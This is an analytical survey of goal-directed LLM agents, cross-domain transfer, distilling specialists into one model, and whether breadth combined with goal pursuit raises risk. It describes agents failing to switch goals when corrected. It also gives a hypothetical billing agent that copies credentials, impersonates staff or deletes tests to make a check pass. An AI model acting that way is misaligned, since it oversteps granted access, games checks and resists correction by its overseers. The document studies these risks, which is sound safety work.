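The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness depends more on the model than on the task. Prompting the models to "really go for it" improved their performance, but they still fell well below their potential. The researchers had to exclude reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about models that developers have since trained heavily on tool use. The scores also cover only goals stated in the prompt.

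Later studies examined whether agents stick to a stated goal under pressure. *Technical Report* (2025) found some goal drift in every agent it tested, partly because the agents increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the run. One worry behind the study was that an agent might pursue an instrumental goal for so long that it came to treat that goal as an end in itself.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models. The agent had to maximise profit for a fictional fund despite pressure from news and stakeholder messages to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but every newer model kept to it apart from minor fluctuations. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned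 to the assigned goal.

In another test, the researchers changed the system prompt partway through, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The long record of the model's own actions, which was still in its context, may have worked like a second prompt. That is a simpler explanation than a lasting goal, since the researchers had assigned the old goal themselves a few steps earlier. The practical problem is much the same under either explanation, because an agent that is hard to distract from its task may also be hard to correct.

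Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b as it navigated small grids. They could decode a coarse map of the model's position and the goal's from its internal activity, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves broadly matched that map. The plan is therefore at least partly in the model, not just inferred by an observer from its behaviour.

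In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This is a very small example of an instrumental subgoal persisting after it stopped being useful. Keys usually matter in stories and games, so the model may have learned that association from text.

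### Why developers turn tools into agents

Developers could choose not to train models to be persistent and instead sell systems that only give advice. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in 2016 that competition would make this unstable. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a person decides whether to follow it.

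Part of the reply is economic. Customers want a task done, not just good advice on how to do it. Requiring a human to approve each action also limits the system's speed. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading operation, even an infinitely fast program can only double its speed. As AI improves, the human accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the gain from removing the human grows.

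Branwen's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system acts when it chooses which data to examine, how long to compute or which experiment to run next, and if it learns to choose well, it can learn more from the same resources. A medical trial that adapts to early results, for example, can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by only communicating. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

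The web research results of Luo and colleagues fit this argument well. Their model answered more questions correctly after it learned to choose what to search for and what to read next. But current models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, which is tool-like because predicting text involves no such choices. Developers then train the models to act on that knowledge.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. The longer runs in the table above support this if "driven" means persistent on an assigned task, but they are not evidence that the model has drives apart from the task.

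Branwen's argument supports making AI systems agents, but it has little bearing on how many kinds of tasks each one should handle. If competition turned translators and route planners into separate agents, each limited to its own work like a self-driving car, much of Drexler's model would still hold.

### Whether pursuit carries over to other fields

How separate such agents can stay depends partly on whether a model that learns to pursue goals in one field can also pursue them in others. Drexler was skeptical of a single system for many tasks, partly because transfer was difficult even between similar video games. If he was right about transfer, training a model to fix software would not also make it a capable agent in other fields, and developers would have to train for each field deliberately.

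Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in four text environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In Sokoban, it pushes a box across a grid to a target. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in SciWorld, it does similar but harder work in a laboratory. The researchers trained the model in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in the others.

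The base model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so for the main comparison it first learned to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own runs from ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent after reinforcement learning in each environment.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
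| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in one environment greatly improved performance there and somewhat reduced it in every other environment. The losses could be much larger without the imitation stage. Without that stage, training in ALFWorld cut success in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%, although success in Sokoban rose slightly, from 12.5% to 14.0%.

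Training in SciWorld did the least damage to the model's other abilities, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues connect this order with how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they measured in characters, and how much planning the task needs, which they estimated from the average length of a run. SciWorld and Sokoban scored fairly high on both. WebShop involved a lot of reading but shorter runs, and ALFWorld had the least to read.

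Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, left the model better at laboratory tasks than training in ALFWorld, whose chores resemble those tasks, so realism did not explain how the environments ranked. The difference was also not just a result of the model learning less in Sokoban. When the researchers doubled the training there, the model's gain exceeded those from ALFWorld and WebShop, yet the training still did less harm to its performance elsewhere.

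With only four environments, almost any pattern could be a coincidence, so the researchers also ran an experiment on the amount of information. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, and left the tasks unchanged. Combined success in the other environments improved in all six comparisons, by 5.7% to 42.5% of its previous level, which makes the amount of information a likely cause. But the model still ended below where it had started in 14 of the 15 individual results, so the added details did not produce positive transfer.

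In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, a study of tool use, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems alone, teaching them to use a Python interpreter, a tool that runs short programs. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, and the format of the tool calls could add or subtract up to another point. The model could call the tool up to five times per problem at first and up to ten times later.

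The researchers then tested the models on three sets of questions that extend beyond mathematics to subjects such as physics, biology and business. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2%, against 44.7% for the ordinary version without the interpreter. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 62.0%, against 51.8%. Giving the ordinary models the interpreter without this training lowered their averages to 38.7% and 46.6%, so access to the interpreter alone does not explain the gain. The comparison isn't a strict before-and-after, because training started from the base models, while the ordinary versions had already been instruction-tuned.

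The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Chen and colleagues changed the subject but kept the tool and the form of the task, which was always to answer a question, often by calculation. Liu and colleagues changed the tools, the possible actions and what counted as success. A model that learns to write a short program and check the result in algebra can do the same in chemistry. But a habit such as opening the fridge and taking the apple is no use in a shop, and learning it can overwrite habits that are useful there.

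Neither study measured persistence separately from success. A model might try just as hard in an unfamiliar environment but fail because it lacks the skills, and its success rate would not show whether it had kept trying. The consistent ordering that Everitt and colleagues found hints that effort carries over between tasks, but all their tasks involved blocks. This gap is important for safety because a model could persist in a field where nobody had trained it to act competently or to recognise what it should leave alone.

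Small models trained in one environment do not automatically become competent in others. A developer that wants one model to code, browse and use office software has to train it on all three and prevent the training for each from damaging the other skills. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes how adding varied agent tasks often caused a commercial model to forget basic reasoning skills. The company countered this by distilling several specialist teacher models into one.

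## Why and how many skills are trained into one model

Kuaishou's remedy for forgetting has become a common way to build general-purpose agent models. A company that uses it already has a capable specialist model for each kind of work, which is roughly what Drexler expected the industry to sell. The company then uses more computing power to combine these models. Companies do this partly because of cost and partly because some customers' jobs span several fields.

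### Breadth of knowledge, skill and access

A component's breadth of knowledge is the range of subjects on which it has usable facts and concepts. Its breadth of skill is the range of tasks it can do to a useful standard. Its breadth of access is how much it can read or change while it runs. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning turn much of it into skill. Whoever deploys the model grants it access, and can widen or withdraw that access without any training because it is not stored in the weights.

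A system can be broad in one of these ways and narrow in the others. Drexler's translator is broad only in knowledge. A backup program may have access to every file in a company, but it has only one skill and no knowledge of what the files mean. A chatbot without tools may have broad knowledge and do many kinds of work, but it can't directly change anything outside the conversation.

Computer use, the skill of reading a screen and operating a mouse and keyboard, makes this separation harder to keep up. It is one skill, but it works on nearly any software that people use, so it can give a model access to many fields at once. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, tested how far this goes. They entered one agent in four competitions at a computer vision conference:

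- travelling through a simulated building to a destination described in words (sixth place);
- finding a destination by putting questions to a guide (third place);
- marking the part of a scanned room that a person would touch to do something, such as a drawer handle (first place);
- picking out and tracking the objects that a phrase describes in a video (second place).

The agent ran on two versions of Google's Gemini Flash, with the same scaffolding, instructions, and mouse and keyboard actions in every competition. Only the software on the screen changed. For each competition, the researchers wrote a program that displayed the scene and had controls for moving, selecting and saving. In the drawer-handle competition, the agent scored 25.88 on one accuracy measure, and the best rival entry scored 21.45.

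Specialist models did some of the visual work. The video program contained SAM 3, which traced the outline of whatever the agent clicked, and the room program contained a model already trained to work with scanned rooms of the same kind. The agent chose where to look, what to click and which outlines to keep. This arrangement looks much like CAIS, with specialist services working under a manager, except that nobody had tuned the managing agent for any of the four jobs. When the researchers let the agent give text commands instead of using the screen, its scores changed by no more than four points. The agent therefore carried over mostly its ability to explore, choose and check, and the screen was a convenient way to apply it.

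Aggarwal and Welleck expect robot control to go the same way. They point out that two years earlier, computer-use agents often needed a separate model to locate buttons, whereas a single model now writes the coordinates of a click as ordinary text. In a small experiment, they trained a standard 9-billion-parameter image-and-text model on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks with a pair of simulated arms. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for a purpose-built robot model trained on the same demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that two arms are an easy case. A humanoid robot has many more motors and would need a more compact way to write its movements.

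### Drexler's forecast and the early doubts

In a section of his 2019 report on end-to-end training, Drexler considered the possibility that specialised parts would disappear. Developers using this method adjust a whole system based on its final results instead of designing and training its parts for separate jobs. Drexler accepted that this challenged his model, because the internal parts of such a system do not correspond to the tasks users care about. But he forecast that reinforcement learning would supply "task-focused competencies" to systems made of many different components.

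Drexler saw no "compelling advantage" in learning radically different tasks together, given how poorly skills transferred at the time. He also thought that separate components would give better results. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child running after a ball, which is common in playgrounds. A component that had learned about people in many settings could supply that knowledge. Similarly, a system for theoretical physics would do better to use a mathematical system than to rediscover the mathematics.

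The playground example supports both specialized services and general-purpose models. It shows that driving benefits from knowledge acquired elsewhere, which is a reason to share that knowledge between tasks. Drexler wanted to put it in a component that many systems could call, but pretraining stores it in the same weights as everything else the model learns, which works just as well for driving.

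He also described what would follow if he was wrong. If end-to-end training produced systems with extremely broad abilities at a competitive cost and quality, developers might no longer be able to identify a system's distinct functions, separate them, and train and test each one intensively. That description fits current models fairly well.

Ngo doubted the forecast because he thought many complex tasks would not divide into separable parts. His example in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* was writing the comments themselves. While writing, he had to keep in mind, and kept revising, an overall impression of Drexler's ideas drawn from conversations, reading and much background knowledge. He could not see how a service that understood ideas would work with another that wrote essays. Ngo accepted modules inside an AI, but he objected to requiring that people specify each module's role,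 or even understand it, because structures that networks had learned were already outperforming structures that people designed.

Shah also suspected that unified agents work better. But in the discussion below his summary, he argued in Drexler's favour that every technique then in use produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that nobody knew how to use such techniques to build a planner without that limit. That may still be right about open-ended goals, but developers could still give one model a broad range of skills by training it on many tasks that each had an end.

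### The cost of one model and of many

Once good performance required enormous training runs, training a new model from scratch for each task became wasteful, because most of what a model learns in such a run is useful for many tasks. Developers therefore began to build foundation models, which are trained once on broad data and then need only a little more training for each use. Many readers of the 2019 report had pictured an industry that trains a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as the task allows. That approach was reasonable when training was cheap.

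A later critic of CAIS illustrated the difference with invented prices. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion.

The conclusion doesn't depend on specialists being so expensive. If the general model costs F, each adaptation costs a, and a specialist costs s from scratch, sharing is cheaper when the number of tasks n satisfies:

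n > F / (s − a)

If a general model costs $999 billion and each specialist costs $100 billion, the general model is cheaper once there are ten or more tasks. The economy contains many more than ten.

Drexler made part of this argument in 2019, in a section on fleets of agents such as self-driving cars. He noted that a developer can pool the experience of N agents and spread the cost of training over all of them, so the cost per agent falls as 1/N. He was thinking of agents with similar tasks, but foundation models extend the saving to agents with different tasks.

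A company can share the first stage of training across its products and still sell specialized ones. Once it has paid for the general model, it could make a thousand adapted copies and compress each so that it runs cheaply. The same critic expected this for work such as translation, but thought it less likely for jobs like running a company, where breadth is useful.

*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) gives a reason to prefer many models even now. Training a model takes computation roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by its number of training tokens. The best number of tokens also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation grows with the square of the model's size. A model with a tenth of the parameters needs a hundredth of the computation. The budget for one 500-billion-parameter model would therefore cover 100 models of 50 billion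 parameters or, counting only computation, 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters, and each would cost a tenth or a hundredth as much to run.

In the same essay, he admits about the 2019 report: "I had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs" (large language models). He still keeps the older framework, but adds general models as one more kind of specialist, used to understand requests and coordinate the other specialists.

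The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the supply of text. Each 50-billion-parameter model learns from a tenth as many tokens as the large model, so 100 of them need ten times as many as the large model does. If each is to be a specialist, much of its text must come from its own field, and many fields may not have enough.

The saving in running costs has also shrunk. In a mixture of experts, only some parts of the network work on each token. Drexler correctly notes that this reduces computation by a constant factor without changing how computation grows with model size, but that factor can be large. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for each token. By that measure, it does about as much computation per token as one of Drexler's 50-billion-parameter specialists, though it needs far more memory.

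### Specialists with a common core

*Orchestrating Intelligence* describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialities that keep branching. A useful specialist model needs some of the core and its own branch. For example, a cardiology model has to follow instructions, understand ordinary language, handle numbers and know basic biology. If every specialist stores the same core, the specialists' combined capacity is less than it first appears.

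Suppose 100 specialists have 50 billion parameters each, and the same core takes up K billion parameters in each one. If we count the core only once, their distinct capacity is K + 100(50 − K) billion parameters.

| Core in each specialist | Distinct capacity of 100 specialists |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 billion |
| 25 billion | 2,525 billion |
| 40 billion | 1,040 billion |
| 45 billion | 545 billion |
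| 50 billion | 50 billion |

Counting the common core once, the specialists together hold more than a single 500-billion-parameter model until the core fills about 91% of each specialist. Parameters are a crude measure of knowledge, but by this measure a common core weakens Drexler's argument for mid-sized specialists without defeating it.

The smallest specialists have a bigger problem. If the core needs 20 billion parameters, a 5-billion-parameter model cannot hold it, and making 10,000 such models does not help. Small models remain useful for tasks that need little general understanding, and most of Drexler's examples are of this kind. He put the strongest vision and speech recognition models as of 2025 at around 2 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest robot control models at around 100 million. He could also point to ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that did very well at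 chemistry.

A common core also changes how a sensible developer would train the specialists. It is cheaper to train one 50-billion-parameter model, at a hundredth of the budget, and specialise copies of it than to teach 100 models the same core separately. This is the method of foundation models. Both arguments about cost therefore support giving specialists a shared general base, and they differ only on whether to keep the specialities in separate copies.

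*RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that's good)* makes a commercial case for separate copies. It proposes that companies pick one task at a time, build a dataset and a benchmark for it, and train a language model on it by reinforcement learning. The essay argues that this is a proven way to get good results, while counting on skill at mathematics to spread to everything else is a gamble. It also argues that a private dataset protects a business better than a clever training trick, which competitors soon copy. The essay describes this approach as a version of CAIS and considers it safer than building a general agent, but concedes that a general model may cost less per task once a company spreads the expense over enough tasks.

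Even if developers have to train each skill separately, they can choose how many models to put the skills in. A large developer can build a thousand datasets and train one model on all of them. The developer then gets the reliability of task-by-task training and has only one product to maintain.

Separate specialists also require work that a calculation of computing power leaves out. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler writes that developers must find where specialization is worthwhile, collect suitable data and judge the results. Hospitals, universities and engineering departments have the expertise for this, but AI companies mostly do not, so they found it easier to scale up general models. Once the specialists exist, someone must choose the right one for each request and give it the relevant information. Drexler expected AI to take over much of this work, and he cited Biomni, a Stanford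 system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools and draws on 59 databases.

OpenAI ran into the problem of divided work with its own products. Operator, released in January 2025, could click and type on websites but was poor at long analysis. Deep research, which followed in February, could read hundreds of pages and write a report but could not log in to a site or operate its controls. Many jobs, such as comparing suppliers and then placing an order, need both. In July 2025 OpenAI combined the two in ChatGPT agent, which could read, click and run code within one task. This also gave one agent the access that OpenAI had previously divided between two.

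### How developers merge specialists

A developer with several specialists can turn them into one model in different ways. Liu, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, compared four:

- merging the weights of the specialists arithmetically;
- fine-tuning a new model to imitate recordings of the specialists at work;
- training one model by reinforcement learning on all the tasks together;
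- multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the new model attempts the tasks and the specialists mark its attempts.

Distillation in general means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. Recordings of a teacher show what to do in the situations that a competent model gets into. A student that makes an early mistake soon finds itself in a situation that the recordings may not contain. On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student act and having the teacher judge what the student wrote, mistakes included. One round works as follows:

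1. The student attempts a task from one of the fields, for example a software repair.
2. The training software passes the student's text to the specialist for that field, which writes nothing itself. It calculates how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens.
3. A formula compares this probability with the student's own and gives each token a score.
4. The training algorithm makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

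Liu, Dao and colleagues give the score in this form:

A_t = clip(log p_teacher(y_t) − log p_student(y_t), C_min, C_max)

Here y_t is the token the student wrote at position t, and both probabilities depend on everything before it. The clip function keeps each score between C_min and C_max, so that a few extreme tokens do not dominate the update. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6. The score is log(0.6 / 0.2) = +1.10, and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave another token 0.4 and the teacher only 0.05, the score is log(0.05 / 0.4) = −2.08. With limits of −2 and +2, clipping would change this to −2.

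This feedback is much more detailed than GRPO's single advantage for a whole run. A teacher can mark down the one wrong coordinate in an otherwise good command. It can also give feedback on tasks that the student never completes. Liu, Dao and colleagues kept such tasks in training and dropped only those that the student already solved every time.

The formula does not include whether the task succeeded. However, the specialists learned from outcomes, and their habits of checking, retrying and working around errors affect the probabilities they assign to tokens. The student can therefore learn to pursue goals from the specialists at this stage without being rewarded for reaching one.

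Developers differ in how they compute the comparison. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The score is −2.08 if the student writes the first token and +0.46 if it writes the second. The average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.56. Reversing its sign gives the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when the two agree. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), Kimi K3 learned from the scores of the tokens it wrote, whereas DeepSeek-V4 learned from the divergence over the whole vocabulary, which doesn't depend on which token the student happens to write.

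### Merging in current models

DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It started each expert from the same base model, trained it on good examples from its field, and then used GRPO with rewards designed for that field. DeepSeek then trained a single student model to match all the experts by on-policy distillation, and released the student as DeepSeek-V4.

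Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, divided the work more finely for Kimi K3. According to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it trained three teacher models each for general, agentic and coding work, with each of the three reasoning at a different length, and then distilled all nine into one model. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes, also gives the number of teachers as nine. Reasoning length, which had differed between teachers, thus became a setting in the final model.

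IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open model for command-line work that combines several of these methods. After running reinforcement learning in separate domains, the developers distilled a group of frozen experts into one model. They also merged the weights of experts they had trained for different command-line programs.

Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) describes one model trained with reinforcement learning in three consecutive stages, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks, and then for general use. Because training in sequence can erode earlier skills, Zhipu AI used on-policy distillation between the stages to help the model keep its reasoning ability while it learned to act.

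These are all open models from Chinese companies, which publish more about their training than the leading American companies do. They show that merging is an established method for large models, but they are not evidence about how Anthropic or OpenAI builds its own.

### What merging keeps and what it loses

If merging made every skill worse, developers would have a reason to keep their specialists separate. The robotics study by Liu, Dao and colleagues is a demanding test of whether it does, because its two fields use different robots, cameras and tools. One field has an arm that moves objects on a table, and the other has a mobile robot that works in a kitchen. The trained model was a planner with 9 billion parameters that looks at camera images and calls tools, while other software moves the motors.

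The merged planner completed 72.9% of the tabletop tasks and 44.8% of the kitchen tasks, better than the specialist for each. Its average was 58.9%, against 56.9% for the two specialists, each tested on its own tasks. All the other merging methods averaged less than the specialists. The two-point gap comes from a single run of 800 tabletop and 250 kitchen attempts, which is too little evidence to conclude that merging improves a planner. The result shows that one model could do both jobs about as well as two models of the same size.

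The merged planner's advantage over joint reinforcement learning was largest on long tasks, where it reached 13 points. On the tabletop tasks, the merged planner reached the 100-turn limit less often than the jointly trained planner (20.3% of attempts versus 31.6%), but it more often stopped on its own with the task unsolved (6.8% versus 2.6%). The way developers combine skills can therefore affect how long a model keeps working on a task, as well as what it can do.

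Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, found losses that ordinary tests of merged models would miss. In a small controlled experiment, they pretrained a model on arithmetic-style problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They trained one copy of it by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then distilled this teacher into a second copy, the student. The student acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76% to 86% on longer problems with 15 to 17.

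They found something similar in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model. After distillation on mathematics problems, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests close to the training material. On harder competition problems, they scored 2% to 16% below the base model they started from. Some of this loss came from the teachers, which had also become worse outside their training. But students also got worse when they learned from Qwen3-32B, a larger general model that was better than them at nearly everything.

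Combining skills within a task was harder still. Wang and colleagues trained students in pairs of skills, such as coding and working with long documents, then tested them on tasks that needed both. The students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. The student trained in coding and long documents improved on every test of the separate skills, but it did about as well on code in long documents as it had before training. This weakens the argument that tasks that cannot be split up need a single model, because a merged model may still need practice at using its skills together.

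Better teachers combined with broader training data eliminated the losses on harder problems. Distillation also lowered scores on those problems less than joint reinforcement learning did, by an average of 11.2 points instead of 15.7. The models had 8 billion parameters and narrow training sets, so the size of the effect in a model like Kimi K3 is unknown. Since broader data was part of the remedy, a developer who finds that merging has damaged a general model will broaden its training further.

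### Specialists as a stage of training

Drexler's forecast describes the middle of this process well. Reinforcement learning supplies focused competence, and at that stage a company such as DeepSeek has separate models for separate fields, each with its own rewards and tests. The company then distills them into one model, which it releases. The robot planner of Liu, Dao and colleagues likewise runs without consulting either specialist after training.

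The process also creates pressure to keep skills, where Drexler expected pressure to remove unneeded ones. Narrow training erodes other skills, but a company that sells a general model treats the erosion as a defect and pays to prevent it. The company has little to gain from dropping a skill, because a student of fixed size needs about the same computation per token whether it learned from two teachers or nine.

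Developers can still test each specialist before they merge it, and could keep it afterwards for comparison. Those tests only roughly predict how the merged model will behave, since it may act differently in situations its training didn't cover and may combine skills that no single specialist had together. Ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so a developer cannot test every combination as thoroughly as Drexler hoped to test a single service.

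## Whether breadth and goal pursuit are more dangerous together than apart

A merged model can work in many fields and has learned to persist until a task is done. The right precaution depends on whether the danger comes mainly from one of these properties or from the combination. If breadth is the main danger, developers should build narrower models. If goal pursuit is, they could keep the breadth and sell systems that only answer questions. If the combination is, giving up either property would help, and putting them in separate components might too.

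### The argument

The case for thinking that the combination is worse than its parts has four premises:

1. Goal pursuit involves a search for routes to an outcome, including routes around obstacles.
2. Breadth enlarges the set of routes.
3. Some of the added routes are harmful, and nobody foresaw them when setting the task.
4. When one component has both properties, no boundary between components exposes the point at which a plan crosses from one field into another.

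Suppose a company's billing program converts invoices into other currencies. It gets exchange rates from an outside supplier by sending an access key, which is a password for software. One morning an automatic test of the program fails, even though the code is fine, because the company's subscription has lapsed and the supplier now rejects the key.

A code-repair service receives the code and the error message and returns a patch, a proposed set of changes. It has no access to the subscription. A good service would report that the code needs no repair, but a bad one might delete the test or write yesterday's exchange rate into the program as a fixed number. Either change would make the failure disappear and could cause trouble later, but the fault would be in the patch, which a programmer can read before accepting.

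An agent receives the same request, along with access to a command line on the company's server, a browser and an employee's email account. It can find the real cause and email the person who manages the subscription, as a sensible colleague would. It can also copy another team's key from a file on the server, renew the subscription with a stored company card, open a trial account under an invented name, or write to the supplier in the employee's name, any of which could make the test pass.

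"More dangerous together" can be given a precise meaning with a simple formula. Let H be the number of harmful routes open to a component during a task, q the average chance that it takes any one of them, and d the chance that someone catches the harm in time. The expected number of harmful routes that it completes is then:

R = H × q × (1 − d)

Suppose breadth raises H from 1 to 10, goal pursuit raises q from 0.1% to 2%, and d is zero. R is 0.001 with neither property, 0.01 with breadth alone, 0.02 with goal pursuit alone and 0.2 with both. Adding the two separate increases to the starting value would give 0.029. The numbers are made up, but any increases in H and q would give the same pattern because their effects multiply.

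The formula also shows how the argument could fail. Breadth might lower q, for instance by making a model better at recognising misconduct. Merging components might leave d unchanged or raise it.

### Four kinds of system

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its environment, weighted by how much changes there matter to people. Goal complexity is how well it can break a goal into subgoals and balance them. Generality is the range of roles and tasks it can handle. The four systems they rated are not recent, but they differ in useful ways.

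| System | Breadth and goal pursuit | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Narrow, with pursuit | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | Narrow, with pursuit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | Broad, with little pursuit | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | Broad, with pursuit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

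The second column is not part of their scheme. Goal complexity comes closest to goal pursuit, but it measures how complicated a goal a system can handle, so a chatbot scores higher than a program that only tries to win. The scores are also two researchers' judgements, not measurements.

The remaining case is a system with a narrow task and no goal pursuit, such as a machine translator. If it mistranslates a safety manual, someone may get hurt, but only after a person has relied on the text. It does not try another method when a sentence is difficult.

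AlphaGo searches hard for a way to win. It found moves that surprised experts, so its developers did not foresee everything it would do. This did not matter for safety, because its moves could change only the state of a game.

ChatGPT-3.5 had far more knowledge and could advise on nearly anything, but it affected the world only through people who read its answers. If asked about the failing test, it might have suggested borrowing another team's key, but the programmer would have had to decide whether to do it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools could carry out such a suggestion itself.

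The self-driving car shows that an agent can be very dangerous without being general. It scores at least as high as the tool-using Claude on every property except generality, and a mistake can kill someone. But engineers and regulators know roughly what its accidents will look like, and they can write road-safety tests for them. They don't need to test whether the car will pursue its goal by means other than driving, such as sending misleading emails.

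Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a separate property because they expect specialised agents to cause problems mostly within their own field, whereas general ones may carry risks across the boundaries between systems or behave unexpectedly in settings where nobody planned to use them. They conclude that an agent's generality helps determine whether rules should cover one sector or several. They do not claim that generality multiplies the danger of the other properties, though their comparison is consistent with that.

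### Whether goal pursuit searches for harmful routes

An agent on a long task cannot simply carry out a plan written beforehand. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, says this is because reality is too large and chaotic for a complete plan. His example, given in a LessWrong discussion of his view, *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, is someone doing biological experiments, who has to see each result before choosing the next step. The billing agent is in the same position when it discovers that the supplier has rejected the key. Its instructions do not cover this, so it must find a way forward or stop.

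One reply in that discussion is that a system can achieve long-run goals without any core component that wants to achieve them. Corporations and language model agents both seem to work this way. This is a reasonable objection to attributing desires to a model, but the argument about routes only requires a trained habit of trying something else after a setback.

Reinforcement learning builds that habit, but it would also have reinforced copying another team's key if doing so had made a test pass in training. The effect on q therefore depends heavily on the training environments and checks. Developers can train the model to stop and ask by penalizing runs that use other people's credentials.

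Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), an essay on his own site, that AI systems lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Developers select models for performing tasks, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. Models can represent goals and act in goal-directed ways, but he regards these as learned abilities that they apply to tasks. He adds that finishing a task on time and within budget means using fewer resources, so it gives no reason to accumulate them.

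The point about survival counts against a lasting goal of self-preservation, but it doesn't remove the risk in the billing example. A tight budget could increase that risk, because copying a key takes seconds while waiting for a colleague to reply may take a day. An objective that rewards speed and ignores harm to others would favour copying the key. Drexler's argument about economy therefore holds only when the objective also penalises unintended effects on people, which he called for in 2019.

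### How many routes breadth adds

A toy example shows roughly how quickly breadth adds possibilities. Suppose the billing agent can work in four fields (code, server administration, the web and email) and every plan has three steps, each in one field. There are then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences of fields. Only four stay in one field throughout, such as code, code, code. The other 60 use more than one.

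A component that can only edit code can carry out one of the 64 three-step sequences, and four single-field components that never communicate can carry out four between them. Putting the four fields in one component adds the other 60, each of which uses more than one field. In general, n fields and k steps give nᵏ − n such sequences, so there would be 1,020 for five-step plans over the same four fields.

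The count does not measure how likely a plan is, whether it makes sense or whether it does harm. It treats all sequences alike, though a trained model will follow a few familiar ones nearly all the time. One of the 60 is reading an error on the server, looking it up on the web and then editing the code, which is an ordinary way to fix a bug. But one of the four sequences that never cross could be the worst of all, if its three steps on the server end by deleting the company's data.

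Breadth matters because it adds different kinds of routes to a goal, with effects on different people. The number of routes alone is a poor guide to the danger. Go has more possible games than there are atoms in the universe, but their moves only affect the board.

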